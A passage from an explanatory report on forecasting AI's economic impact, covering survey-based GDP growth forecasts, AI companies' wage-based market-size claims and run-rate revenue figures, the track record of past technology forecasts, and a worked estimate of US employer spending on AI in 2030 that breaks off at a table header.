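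Respondents first gave their overall forecasts, then a forecast for each of three levels of AI ability in 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI does most mental and physical tasks better than people, and as cheaply and reliably as people do them now. The questionnaire described what AI could do, and respondents judged how quickly firms would use it. The table shows median forecasts of yearly US GDP growth, with the two groups of AI specialists combined.

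| Group | 2025–29 | 2025–29, rapid progress | 2045–49 | 2045–49, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The overall forecast of 2.5% is a little above the 2.0% that governments and private forecasters typically predict for the next few years. Under rapid progress, the forecasts for the late 2040s range from 3.5% to 5.3%, compared with an average of about 4.1% in the post-war boom of 1951 to 1973. No group's forecast came near 18%, although in the rapid scenario AI has much of the ability that Korinek and Suh assumed.

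The most common reason economists gave was delay, since electricity, cars and personal computers each took decades to affect productivity. They also cited shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars.

Karger and colleagues found from the survey answers that most of the variation in economists' long-run forecasts came from different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy. This finding points against Cunningham's 2025 argument that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and disagree about how good AI will get.

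Economists' growth forecasts plausibly differ more because they disagree about how fast the economy would grow under rapid AI progress than because they disagree about how likely that progress is. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, raising its probability from 6.7% to 20% raises expected growth by only 0.13 points. But the economists' combined range for growth under rapid progress in 2025–29 ran from 1.2% to 6.4%. That range overstates their disagreement because it includes each person's own uncertainty, but it is still far wider than 0.13 points.

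Respondents gave full ranges only for the overall case and the rapid one, so Karger and colleagues had to work out the rest. Depending on the question, between 11% and 21% of economists' answers implied an impossible range. The sample is also small and self-selected. Of 4,866 experts contacted, 147 finished the survey, which took about eight hours, and only two of the final 69 economists were in the "well-known" group. Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists by experience and region, which had little effect on the results.

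Cunningham and the survey may both be right, because they compared different people. Published models differ most in how much work they assume AI does. Acemoglu assumes 4.6% of tasks, while Korinek and Suh assume all of them. The surveyed economists all received the same description of AI, so the remaining differences between their forecasts had to come from economics.

The survey's medians can also hide a small chance of a very large outcome. Economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance on average. Someone who accepted that chance, but expected 18% growth if it happened and 2.5% otherwise, would have an expected growth rate of 4.7%, even though the most likely outcome would still be 2.5%.

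### Measured effects so far

Goldman Sachs' *AI is showing very positive signs of boosting GDP*, published a year after the 15% forecast, quotes Joseph Briggs, one of the economists behind it. Briggs had seen little effect on productivity growth, but thought the early signals were very positive. The bank had not expected a measurable effect on US GDP until 2027.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows large gains on particular tasks but small ones in broader measures. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) reviews experiments that found big improvements in writing, consulting and customer support. In the support study, agents with an AI assistant were 14% more productive in the first month and about 25% more productive after three months. But Danish government records show that workers who adopted chatbots had almost the same earnings and hours as before.

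Employment data are harder to interpret. Karger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, which found a 13% relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The Danish researchers found a similar fall, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted AI, so something other than AI may have caused it.

Economy-wide data are not yet enough to distinguish between most of the forecasts. American TFP grew by about 1.0% a year in the five years to 2025, and Acemoglu's extra 0.07 points would be lost in normal fluctuations. Goldman's extra 1.5 points of labour productivity growth, on top of about 1.9%, would be obvious within a few years. The data showed no such jump by 2025.

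The share of work that people do with AI is easier to track, and it offers a rough check on Acemoglu's most doubtful input, his forecast that AI will affect 4.6% of tasks after ten years. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that people used AI in 3.35% of American work hours in 2024, and the economists they surveyed expected 10.1% by 2030. An hour with some AI help is a looser measure than a task firms have automated, but adoption looks set to exceed 4.6%.

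If each assisted hour saved 27% and labour's share were 57%, the rise from 3.35% to 10.1% would add about 1.0% to TFP over six years, or 0.17 points a year. That is more than twice Acemoglu's rate and close to the increase of about 0.2 points that the economists forecast, which would bring TFP growth to 1.2% a year by 2030.

Under rapid progress, they expected AI to assist 24.2% of work hours, which adds about 0.5 points a year by the same formula. But their TFP forecast rises by a full point. For that to happen, AI would have to save about twice as much per assisted hour as in the early experiments, or bring gains that the formula leaves out, such as faster research.

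## Forecasts of AI revenue and of the market AI firms could serve

Forecasts of how much AI will add to economic output depend heavily on how much work firms hand over to it. AI companies preparing to sell shares have used the same idea to estimate their market. They count the wages of people whose work AI might do, or the sales of every business that uses digital technology, and arrive at tens of trillions of dollars a year. Their revenue is hundreds of times smaller and growing so fast that an analyst can derive two very different forecasts for next year from one prospectus.

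### Counting wages instead of software

A company that sells accounting software normally calculates its total addressable market by multiplying the number of possible users by the software's price. A firm that employs ten bookkeepers at $60,000 a year each and pays $500 a year per person for software adds $5,000 to that market. If the seller assumes that AI could do the bookkeeping itself, it counts the bookkeepers' salaries instead, and the same firm adds $600,000.

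Measuring the market by workers' pay instead of software spending also makes a large difference for the economy as a whole. An analyst quoted in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) estimated that businesses outside China spend almost $1.5 trillion a year on software. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimates that the world's knowledge workers are paid more than $40 trillion, about 27 times as much.

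There is a reasonable argument for counting the wages paid for work that AI could replace as part of its market. In *Anthropic wants investors to believe its 'total addressable market'* (Nolan, 2026), Alex Brunicki, an investor at Backed VC, says that Claude arguably replaces the work of writing code from start to finish, so its market is essentially the labour market for that work. Existing software sales would be too low a ceiling for such a product, just as existing taxi fares were for Uber. But a wage bill measures what customers might stop paying staff, not what they would pay an AI company.

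### SpaceX's $28.5 trillion

In its May 2026 prospectus, SpaceX put its total addressable market at $28.5 trillion a year, including $26.5 trillion in AI. The company builds rockets, runs the Starlink satellite network and develops the Grok AI models. Its 2025 revenue was $18.7 billion, according to *SpaceX IPO targets $28.5 trillion total addressable market* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

The research newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM*, reconstructed most of the parts from the sources that SpaceX cited.

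| Part | Size | Likely basis |
|---|---|---|
| Space | $370 billion | Spacecraft, launches and related services |
| Satellite broadband | $870 billion | 1.75 billion households at about $42 a month |
| Satellite mobile service | $740 billion | 6.5 billion devices at about $9.50 a month |
| AI infrastructure | $2.4 trillion | Rent on the chips in the world's AI data centres |
| Consumer AI subscriptions | $760 billion | 5.5 billion people at about $11.75 a month |
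| Digital advertising | $600 billion | World spending on digital advertising |
| Enterprise applications | $22.7 trillion | The world's digital economy |

The last row makes up 80% of the total. Cape Fear Advisors traced the figure to the Digital Cooperation Organization, a group of governments founded by Saudi Arabia and five other countries. The organisation estimated the size of the digital economy, which it defines as activity that is "reliant on, significantly enhanced, or enabled by digital technologies". This includes online shopping, card payments and film streaming. "Enterprise applications" usually means business software, for which 2030 forecasts range from $1.1 trillion to $1.4 trillion. Using these forecasts instead would cut SpaceX's total to about $7 trillion.

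The digital economy also includes telecoms, data centres and online advertising, so SpaceX probably counted those markets twice, once within the $22.7 trillion and again as separate items. SpaceX said its global estimates left out China and Russia, but $22.7 trillion is the organisation's figure for the whole world. If Cape Fear Advisors identified the source correctly, SpaceX's largest estimate includes both countries.

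In the smaller rows, SpaceX assumes that everyone subscribes. For mobile service, for example, it assumes that every phone owner outside China and Russia pays for satellite coverage to supplement an ordinary network. Analysts forecast that this whole market will be worth $15 billion to $30 billion in 2030, at most a twenty-fifth of SpaceX's figure.

SpaceX gave no year for its market estimates. Its $2.4 trillion figure for AI infrastructure appears to combine demand for computing in 2030 with the 2025 price of renting a chip, $3.33 an hour. That price was about $8 in early 2023. If it fell to $1.75 by 2030, as Cape Fear Advisors projects, the estimate would shrink to about $1.3 trillion.

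### Anthropic's $30 trillion and $40 trillion

In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors its market was worth more than $30 trillion, based on all the work that AI models could do. Three weeks later Anthropic had still not explained how it reached that figure, according to *Anthropic的30万亿美元叙事* (2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经).

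Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on October 26 with a larger number but a narrower claim. In a passage quoted by Cape Fear Advisors (2026) in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Anthropic wrote that the work of knowledge workers "represented more than $40 trillion in economic value globally in 2025". A note on method defines this value as their wages. Anthropic said it had the potential to make these workers "meaningfully more productive", but it did not estimate how much of the $40 trillion it could serve or win.

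Headlines described the wage bill as a "market opportunity", as in Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity* (2026). But if AI makes a lawyer more productive, the employer still pays the lawyer. Counting the whole salary as AI's market is like counting the full price of a car as nanotechnology's market because the car has a nanoparticle coating. In the experiments Acemoglu used, AI saved an average of 27% of labour cost. The same saving on the $40 trillion wage bill for all knowledge work would be $10.8 trillion, and customers would keep much of that rather than pay it to AI firms.

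The $40 trillion may also be too high an estimate of knowledge workers' pay. World output is about $120 trillion, and workers receive a little over half of it, so $40 trillion would be nearly two-thirds of all the pay in the world.

Technology companies are a more useful comparison than GDP. The 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American shares, had combined sales of about $2.4 trillion last year, according to Vested Finance's *Anthropic claims a potential $30T market*. Anthropic's figure is 17 times that.

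### Uber, WeWork and Amazon

Press accounts by Nolan and by Dina (2026), in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more*, put Uber's 2019 market-size claim at $6 trillion. That is roughly the passenger part of the claim, which Uber's prospectus put at $5.7 trillion. Uber added $2.8 trillion for food and $3.8 trillion for freight, for a total of $12.3 trillion.

WeWork, which rented out shared offices, published its prospectus a few months later. The company estimated its potential market at $1.6 trillion by multiplying 255 million potential members in 280 cities by its average revenue per member. Some newspapers reported $3 trillion.

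Amazon's prospectus of 1997 was far more modest. It cited world book sales of $82 billion, and Amazon sold books.

| Company | Market in the prospectus | Yearly revenue at the time | Market ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 1997 | $82 billion | $15.7 million | 5,200 |
| Uber, 2019 | $12.3 trillion | $11.3 billion | 1,100 |
| WeWork, 2019 | $1.6 trillion | $1.8 billion | 880 |
| SpaceX, 2026 | $28.5 trillion | $18.7 billion | 1,500 |
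| Anthropic, 2026 | $40 trillion | $67.8 billion | 590 |

Anthropic's revenue in the table is its third-quarter 2026 figure multiplied by four. Amazon has the highest ratio of market size to revenue because its sales were tiny when it went public, yet its claim was the most careful. A market hundreds of times a company's sales is therefore not evidence of exaggeration. Amazon's figure was sound because it counted what customers already paid for the product Amazon sold.

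Amazon's 1997 market figure was still a poor guide to the company's future. Its 2024 sales were $638 billion, nearly eight times that figure, because it moved far beyond books. WeWork withdrew its offering within weeks and went bankrupt in 2023.

### The price of AI work

To turn a wage bill into revenue, a forecaster needs two more numbers:

AI revenue = W × s × p

- W is the yearly pay for the work.
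- s is the share of that work, by value, that AI does.
- p is the price of the AI as a fraction of the wage it replaces.

A total addressable market based on wages sets both s and p at 100%. No employer would accept a p of 100%, since replacing staff would save nothing. The table shows yearly revenue for all AI sellers combined if W is $40 trillion.

| Share of work AI does | Price 100% of the wage | Price 10% | Price 1% |
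|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $40 trillion | $4 trillion | $400 billion |
| 25% | $10 trillion | $1 trillion | $100 billion |
| 5% | $2 trillion | $200 billion | $20 billion |

The largest figure is 2,000 times the smallest, and every cell uses the same wage bill.

One entrepreneur in the Yicai article had a team of 20 two years ago and now gets more done with a core team of two and Anthropic's coding tool. Suppose the other 18 people each earned $100,000 a year and the AI costs $100,000 a year. The market measured by wages is then $1.8 million a year, but the AI seller receives $100,000, so p is about 6%.

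The company that makes the model may not receive all the wages that AI saves. In a hypothetical example from 第一财经, the customer keeps $20 of a saved wage as profit, the cloud provider gets $5 and the firm that built the specialised agent gets $5. Competition passes more of the savings to customers, and the model company gets only part of what remains.

Another problem with the calculation is that it uses today's wages. If AI could do all knowledge work at a tenth of the cost, few employers would keep paying people the old rate, and the $40 trillion would shrink.

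### Falling prices

Estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper vary widely. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In its example, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell much faster than that average, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a 750-fold drop. Fortune (2026) reported that the price of running models falls only 30% to 50% a year, and attributed the decline to competition from models that anyone can download.

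Take the middle cell of the table, where AI does a quarter of the work at a tenth of the wage and earns $1 trillion. If prices fall for two years and the amount of work stays the same, revenue becomes:

- $490 billion if prices fall 30% a year
- $250 billion if they fall 50% a year
- $6 billion if they fall 13-fold a year

The highest result is more than 80 times the lowest after only two years.

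AI revenue has so far risen as prices fell, because customers bought much more. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue rose from $787 million in 2025 to more than $11.5 billion in 2026, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. If its prices for a given level of performance fell 13-fold over that year, customers bought about 190 times as much, which would imply a price elasticity of demand of about −2.

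The calculation probably overstates the effect of price, since the models also improved and Anthropic may have won customers from rivals. Epoch AI's measure tracks the cost of matching the performance of earlier models, while many customers pay for the newest ones. Models released in the six months to September 2026 brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. A forecaster who assumes that p will fall 13-fold a year therefore assumes that customers will stop upgrading.

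### Run rate and reported revenue

AI companies often announce a *run rate*, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. Anthropic calculates its own by multiplying 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adding a month of subscription revenue multiplied by 12. The table compares its run rates in 2026 with the revenue in its accounts, using figures from the Yicai article and from Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies.

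| Quarter of 2026 | Reported revenue | Reported revenue × 4 | Run rates announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $18.9 billion | |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $46.2 billion | $30 billion in April, $47 billion in May |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $67.8 billion | $65 billion in July |
| Fourth | | | $80 billion in October |

The two measures agree well when they cover the same months but differ widely when a forecaster compares a run rate with a full year's revenue. Anthropic's revenue for the twelve months to September was about $35 billion, if the last quarter of 2025 brought in roughly $2 billion. A forecast that starts from the October run rate has a base 2.3 times that amount.

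Assuming that a run rate will keep growing at the same pace is riskier still. Anthropic's run rate rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April 2026. If it had kept growing 3.3-fold every three months, it would have reached $1.1 trillion by the end of 2026. In November Anthropic reported a run rate of $81 billion.

Accounting rules can also affect comparisons between companies. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that Anthropic records the full price of these sales as revenue and the marketplaces' fees as a cost. If the fees were 20%, a company that recorded only what it received would show about 10% less revenue from the same sales.

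### Two forecasts from one prospectus

Anthropic's first filing included revenue figures for six quarters and a ratio from which readers could work out a seventh. Quarterly revenue rose from $197 million at the end of 2024 to about $16.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that the next year's revenue would be about $82 billion if the latest slowdown continued, and at least $193 billion at each of eight growth rates taken from the filing.

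Simple rules reproduce both figures. Revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. If it grows 47% in each of the next four quarters, revenue over those quarters totals $193 billion. If the growth rate instead keeps falling by about two-thirds each quarter, as it did between the second and third, revenue grows 15% in the next quarter, then 5%, and almost nothing by the fourth, for a total of $82 billion.

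The whole gap between the forecasts comes from how they interpret one quarter's revenue. Anthropic added about $5.4 billion of revenue in the third quarter, after $6.8 billion in the second, the first time on record that a quarter added less than the one before. That could be the start of a plateau or just a poor three months, and early data on an S-shaped curve can't show which. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought a poor quarter more likely, citing strong rival models and customers' dislike of some of Anthropic's own.

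The choice greatly affects investors' estimated returns. Cape Fear Advisors assumed that an investor bought shares at a valuation of $2 trillion, the top of the range under discussion before the listing, and that revenue after the first year grew as fast as Alphabet's did in its best decade. The investor would earn 2.2% to 4.5% a year on the low path and 11.4% to 13.9% on the high one, while US government bonds paid about 5%.

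Newer figures make the low forecast look less likely. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run* (Ehsan, 2026) reports a run rate of $81 billion from the November filing. That is already nearly equal to the low forecast for the whole year, so sales would have to stop growing immediately for that forecast to be right. However, Anthropic warned that growth may slow, and a run rate is based on about a month of sales, which one popular release can raise.

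### How earlier forecasts fared

Anthropic's forecast of its own revenue was too low. In late 2025 the company told investors that its annualized revenue could reach $70 billion by 2028, according to Fortune (2025), but it passed that figure by October 2026.

By August 2026 Anthropic was forecasting $200 billion in revenue for 2028 (Duprey, 2026, *Anthropic Expects Mind-Blowing $200 Billion Revenue in 2028 as IPO Looms*). Nolan described a similar figure as an ambition for the end of the decade. From the third quarter's pace, revenue would have to grow nearly 80% a year to reach $200 billion in 2028, but only about 30% a year to reach it in 2030.

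OpenAI, by contrast, had been falling short of its revenue targets as of June, according to Fortune. A forecaster who had looked only at Anthropic would have concluded that AI companies underestimate their own revenue.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, made the widest comparison in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). He scored 18 months of forecasts about AI and found that most were too low.

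- Superforecasters missed by the most, along with the public.
- AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow.
- Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they reached $100 billion in July. Of that, Anthropic accounted for $65 billion, leaving about $35 billion for OpenAI. If OpenAI's revenue stayed at that rate, the combined total was about $116 billion by November, 1.3 times the forecast. Todd, whose forecasts were more bullish than most, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

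A revenue error of 1.3 times is small compared with the other errors in technology forecasts, and the forecasters were predicting a market that already existed. Todd's results are also less independent than the number of questions suggests. Faster progress in AI raises both benchmark scores and revenue, so a single surprise can make dozens of forecasts wrong in the same direction. The choice of questions also affects the results, because forecasters tend to ask about measures that are already moving. A review of forecasts for start-up revenue or robotaxi fleets could have found that the cautious ones were more accurate.

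Even so, company leaders, who had an interest in high numbers, came closer to the outcome than the outsiders did.

### Whether the revenue will last

Sceptics mostly accept that AI revenue has grown quickly but doubt that it can grow enough to justify what investors pay. Jared Bernstein, a former White House economist, and Ryan Cummings calculated in *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO* (2026) that a company valued at $2 trillion would need $519 billion of revenue in 2031 to justify that price. They assumed that investors want a return of 10% a year, that the shares will then sell for 21.3 times earnings, and that the company will keep 23.7% of revenue as profit. Those assumptions give about $640 billion, which strengthens their case.

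Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, an analyst's note from the data firm PitchBook, calculated that a valuation of $965 billion would require revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. These figures are conditional on a share price and are not estimates of what customers will buy. If they were read as forecasts, a higher share price would look like evidence of a bigger market.

The sceptics' strongest evidence is that AI companies' spending commitments last longer than their customer contracts. Many of Anthropic's customers pay for what they use and sign no multiyear contract, while its agreements to buy computing run for years and include minimum payments. Bernstein and Cummings put these commitments at $795 billion over ten years, of which $516 billion is broadly impossible to cancel. The $795 billion averages about $80 billion a year, roughly equal to Anthropic's October run rate. Fortune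 reported a similar mismatch at Oracle, which had $248 billion of data-centre leases lasting 15 to 19 years and customer contracts that often last five.

Anthropic has some room to adjust. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), about $214 billion of its arrangements depend on other companies' financing or approvals, or can end early.

Customer concentration is a smaller worry than it first appears. By Sacra's figures, Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but only 21% in the third quarter. Fried reports that nearly 2,000 customers pay at least $1 million a year, and that half of the Fortune 500 pay at least $100,000. Anthropic accounts for less than 0.1% of those large companies' total costs, so its sales to them could grow tenfold and still be under 1%.

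Some of the current revenue is less secure. Anthropic said that 5% to 7% of its revenue came from customers who were breaking its rules. Outside experts believe that much of this came from competitors who were querying its models to train their own. Anthropic would lose those sales if it enforced its rules, but could lose others to the competitors' cheaper models if it didn't.

### Companies that pay each other

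Amazon and Google are among Anthropic's largest investors. They also sell it computing power, sell its models to their own customers and compete with it. Money that circulates among such companies can make the AI market look larger than the amount outside customers spend.

Suppose a bank pays $100 for Claude through Amazon's marketplace. Anthropic records $100 of revenue, then pays Amazon a $10 fee and $40 for computing, which Amazon records as $50 of its own revenue. Adding the two companies' AI revenue gives $150, although the bank spent only $100. Adding the sales of nanotubes, coatings and cars double-counted nanotechnology revenue in the same way.

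Revenue forecasts for different AI firms can overlap heavily. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX for computing could reach $3.1 billion a month, or about $37 billion a year, twice SpaceX's total revenue in 2025, though either company can end the arrangement with 90 days' notice. A forecast of SpaceX's AI revenue therefore depends partly on Anthropic's revenue, and adding forecasts for the two companies would count many of the same dollars twice.

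Outsiders can't easily subtract the overlap. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships, only four of which both sides named. For example, Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the network company Akamai, but its prospectus does not mention Akamai.

The more serious criticism is that investors' money comes back to them as sales. If Amazon invests $10 billion in an AI company that spends it all on Amazon's computing, Amazon's revenue rises by $10 billion without any new outside customer. The evidence for this is weak in Anthropic's case. By Mowshowitz's count, the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, so customers, not investors, were covering most of its bills.

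## How to read a forecast and how to build one

Forecasts of AI companies' revenue go back only a few years. Researchers have checked larger and older collections of technology forecasts, and the share they counted as successful ranges from about one in eight to three in four. Much of that range comes from differences in how each researcher defined success.

### What became of past forecasts

Marketing professor Steven Schnaars examined forecasts of growth markets in his 1989 book *Megamistakes*. According to *Flawed Forecasts*, a review in The Christian Science Monitor, he surveyed dozens of corporate studies and press forecasts and found that only about 20% were accurate. *Back to the future again* gives the figure as less than a quarter of predicted growth markets. The errors were large, and the forecasts tended to be too high. For example, a 1972 forecast predicted that moving sidewalks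 would be a $6 billion business in the 1980s.

This sample is one-sided. A growth market that grows faster than predicted still counts as a success, so nearly all the failures are forecasts that were too high. AT&T's forecast of 900,000 mobile phones would not have been included, because it predicted a small market. The 20% therefore measures how often predicted booms happen, and is weak evidence of whether forecasters in general aim too high.

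In extracts reproduced in *Quote dump for Megamistakes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Schnaars called most growth forecasts "grossly optimistic" but made an exception for computers, where bold forecasts had kept coming true. The explanation given there is that computers kept improving and getting cheaper for decades, while change in other industries was erratic. AI services have followed the same pattern as computers so far.

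Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, judged forecasts by later sales. The magazine *Technology Review* picked 40 "breakthrough" technologies in 2001 and from 2003 to 2005, and Funk looked up the size of their markets, mostly as of 2015. Seven were too vague to size. Of the other 33, four had passed $10 billion and 14 were below $100 million. Lowering the threshold for success to $1 billion would raise the number of successes from four to 12. The magazine also missed eight technologies that passed $10 billion, including smartphones at $400 billion. Funk picked those eight with hindsight, and the sales figures came from firms such as BCC and Gartner, whose totals depend heavily on what they count.

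Forecasts are much more likely to be judged correct if the technology only has to exist. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) took 81 statements about 2020 from books and reports of the 1990s, including one novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored each statement from 0 to 1, giving a 1 if any country had a tested system, even if no army had bought it. The average score was 0.76. The success rate is 81% if half-right forecasts count as right, and 89% if forecasts that only pointed to a promising line of research also count. Kott and Perconti left out vague statements and did not count technologies that the forecasters failed to foresee.

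Their forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for those about weapons, armour and vehicles. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reported a similar split. A panel judged fewer than half of 100 forecasts from 1967 to be good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communications met that standard.

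In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested whether forecasts got the date right. They counted a forecast as successful if the event came within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year, so a ten-year forecast could miss by up to three years and still count. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, and 14% of longer ones did.

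Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the same rule to forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents, on subjects from population to spacecraft. About 35% of the 435 forecasts that Mullins could check passed, and the rate was nearly the same at ten years as at more than twenty. The similar pass rates don't mean distant forecasts are as precise, because the rule allows more error over longer periods. A twenty-year forecast passes even if the event comes six years late. In a market growing 40% a year, a forecast that predicts each market size six years too early is 7.5 times too high.

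| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Share successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnaars | Growth markets, from dozens of studies | The market appeared roughly as forecast | About 20% |
| Funk | 33 "breakthrough" technologies | Sales above $10 billion | 12% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies | A tested system exists | 76% |
| Albright | 100 innovations, from 1967 | A panel called it good and timely | Under 50% |
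| Fye and colleagues | Technology events | Right date, within 30% of the period | 38% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 events in six fields | Right date, within 30% of the period | 35% |

Mullins found that predicted dates were as likely to be too early as too late, which seems to contradict Schnaars. But the samples differ, because Mullins included forecasts of city populations and farm output, where forecasters had no product to promote.

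The researchers excluded about 325 of Mullins's forecasts because they could not determine the outcomes in the time they had. The success rate would be 20% if all of those forecasts had failed and 63% if all had succeeded.

In both studies that tested whether forecasts got the date right, accuracy depended on the forecasting method. In Mullins's sample, 48% of forecasts that extended a measured trend passed, compared with 16% of those based on expert opinion. But the expert forecasts all came from a single 1964 RAND study, so the gap may reflect weaknesses in that study. Forecasts about the economy had the lowest pass rate of any field, at 18%, which is discouraging for market-size forecasts.

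Forecasts over shorter periods are more accurate. *The Accuracy of Business Week's Industry Outlook Survey* found that 80% of the magazine's one-year outlooks correctly predicted an industry's direction. *Forecasting Methods for Marketing* (Armstrong, Brodie and McIntyre, 1987) cites a survey of companies' new products in which the median sales forecast missed by 26%, with an optimistic bias of about 22%. Even two-year forecasts can be far off. In 1996 the research firm IDC expected the world chip market to reach $300 billion in two years, but Computerworld put the actual figure at about $125 billion, after a financial crisis in Asia.

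Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins's study for a charitable foundation but writes in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that he could learn little from it, because the old forecasters had rarely given probabilities. A forecaster who is right 35% of the time is overconfident if they claimed 90% confidence but well calibrated if they claimed 35%. Muehlhauser also rejected the random guess that both date studies used as a benchmark. The success rates are therefore best used as a warning against overconfidence. Correcting a particular forecast still requires breaking it into its parts and checking each one.

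### Reading a forecast, in order

AT&T's picture telephone makes a good exercise because its outcome is now known. In 1969 the Institute for the Future, working for AT&T, forecast that 3 million picture telephones would be in use in the United States in 1985, generating revenue of $5 billion.

1. **Find the original document.** The forecast comes from a study called *A Long Look Ahead*. Schnaars retold it, and the LessWrong post copied Schnaars, so a reader of the post is two steps from the source, and conditions can vanish at each step.
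2. **Find the year, region and unit.** These are 1985, the United States and dollars of revenue, presumably for one year. The quotation doesn't say whether they are 1969 or 1985 dollars, and prices nearly tripled in between.
3. **Find what is counted.** The $5 billion is revenue from the sets, with nothing deducted for ordinary calls or business trips that they would replace.
4. **Find the base figure.** It was close to zero, so there was no growth rate to test. Where a base exists, the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) suggests asking whether the data are current and complete, who gathered them and how, and whether the source gains from a particular reading.
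5. **Work out the adoption share and the spending per adopter.** Three million sets for about 87 million households is 3%, which sounds cautious. But $5 billion divided by 3 million is $1,667 a set, or $139 a month.
6. **List the conditions.** Callers had to want to be seen, and to want it enough to pay for it. Schnaars suggested asking who the customers are, how many there are, and whether the product gives them anything the current one doesn't.
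7. **Find the sponsor.** AT&T had been developing the product for decades.
8. **Compare the total with something known.** American GDP was about $1 trillion in 1969, so $5 billion was 0.5% of it, which raises no alarm. The spending per set does. If the forecast used 1969 dollars, each set cost more than a sixth of the median family's income, so nearly all the buyers had to be companies.

Customers kept their ordinary telephones because of the price. The division in step 5, a test that takes a few seconds, exposed the weakness.

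### Building a forecast for 2030

A forecast should begin with a question that someone could later settle. The question here is how much employers in the United States will pay for AI services in calendar year 2030, in 2026 dollars. This includes subscriptions and usage charges. It excludes consumer spending, computer chips, and what software firms pay AI companies for models they resell, since the final customer's bill already includes those payments.

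spending = workers in computer-based jobs × share whose employer pays × yearly spending per covered worker

Each input gets a low, a middle and a high value, with a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. No published source measures exactly these quantities for 2030, so the values are based on estimates of related quantities.

**Workers.** About 160 million Americans have jobs. Acemoglu treated 20% of work tasks as exposed to AI, the Penn Wharton team treated 40% of GDP as exposed, and Goldman Sachs expected AI to replace or assist 70% of workers. Applying those shares to the 160 million gives 32 million, 64 million and 112 million workers. These figures are substitutes for a count of computer-based jobs, and the lowest is probably too low.

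**Share whose employer pays.** The low value is 25%. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected AI to assist 10.1% of all work hours by 2030. If all those hours are in computer-based jobs, they make up 25% of the hours in such jobs, using the middle count of jobs. The middle value is 45%, from Penn Wharton's assumption that 40% to 50% of workers will use AI after ten years. For the high value, the economists' figure under rapid progress is 24.2% of all hours, or 60% of the hours in computer-based jobs. The share of workers must be higher than 60% because few people would use AI in every hour, and 80% is a guess.

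**Spending per covered worker.** The high value is $27,000 a year, which is all of Acemoglu's 27% saving on a worker who costs $100,000 a year. An obvious candidate for the low value is $360 a year, because Microsoft launched its Copilot assistant for office workers at $30 a month in 2023. The midpoint between the two on a logarithmic scale is about $3,100.

These values fail the last step of the reader's procedure. They give a middle forecast of $90 billion and a low end of about $9 billion. By November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI together were earning at a rate of about $116 billion a year. If American employers supply half of that, they are already paying about $58 billion a year, roughly six times the low end.

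Today's spending gives a better low value. $58 billion spread over 45% of 64 million workers comes to about $2,000 per worker. The true figure is higher if employers now pay for fewer than 45% of those workers, and including sellers other than Anthropic and OpenAI would raise it too. With $2,000 as the low value, the midpoint becomes $7,300.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Forecast at the low value | Forecast at the high value | Share of the uncertainty |
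|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
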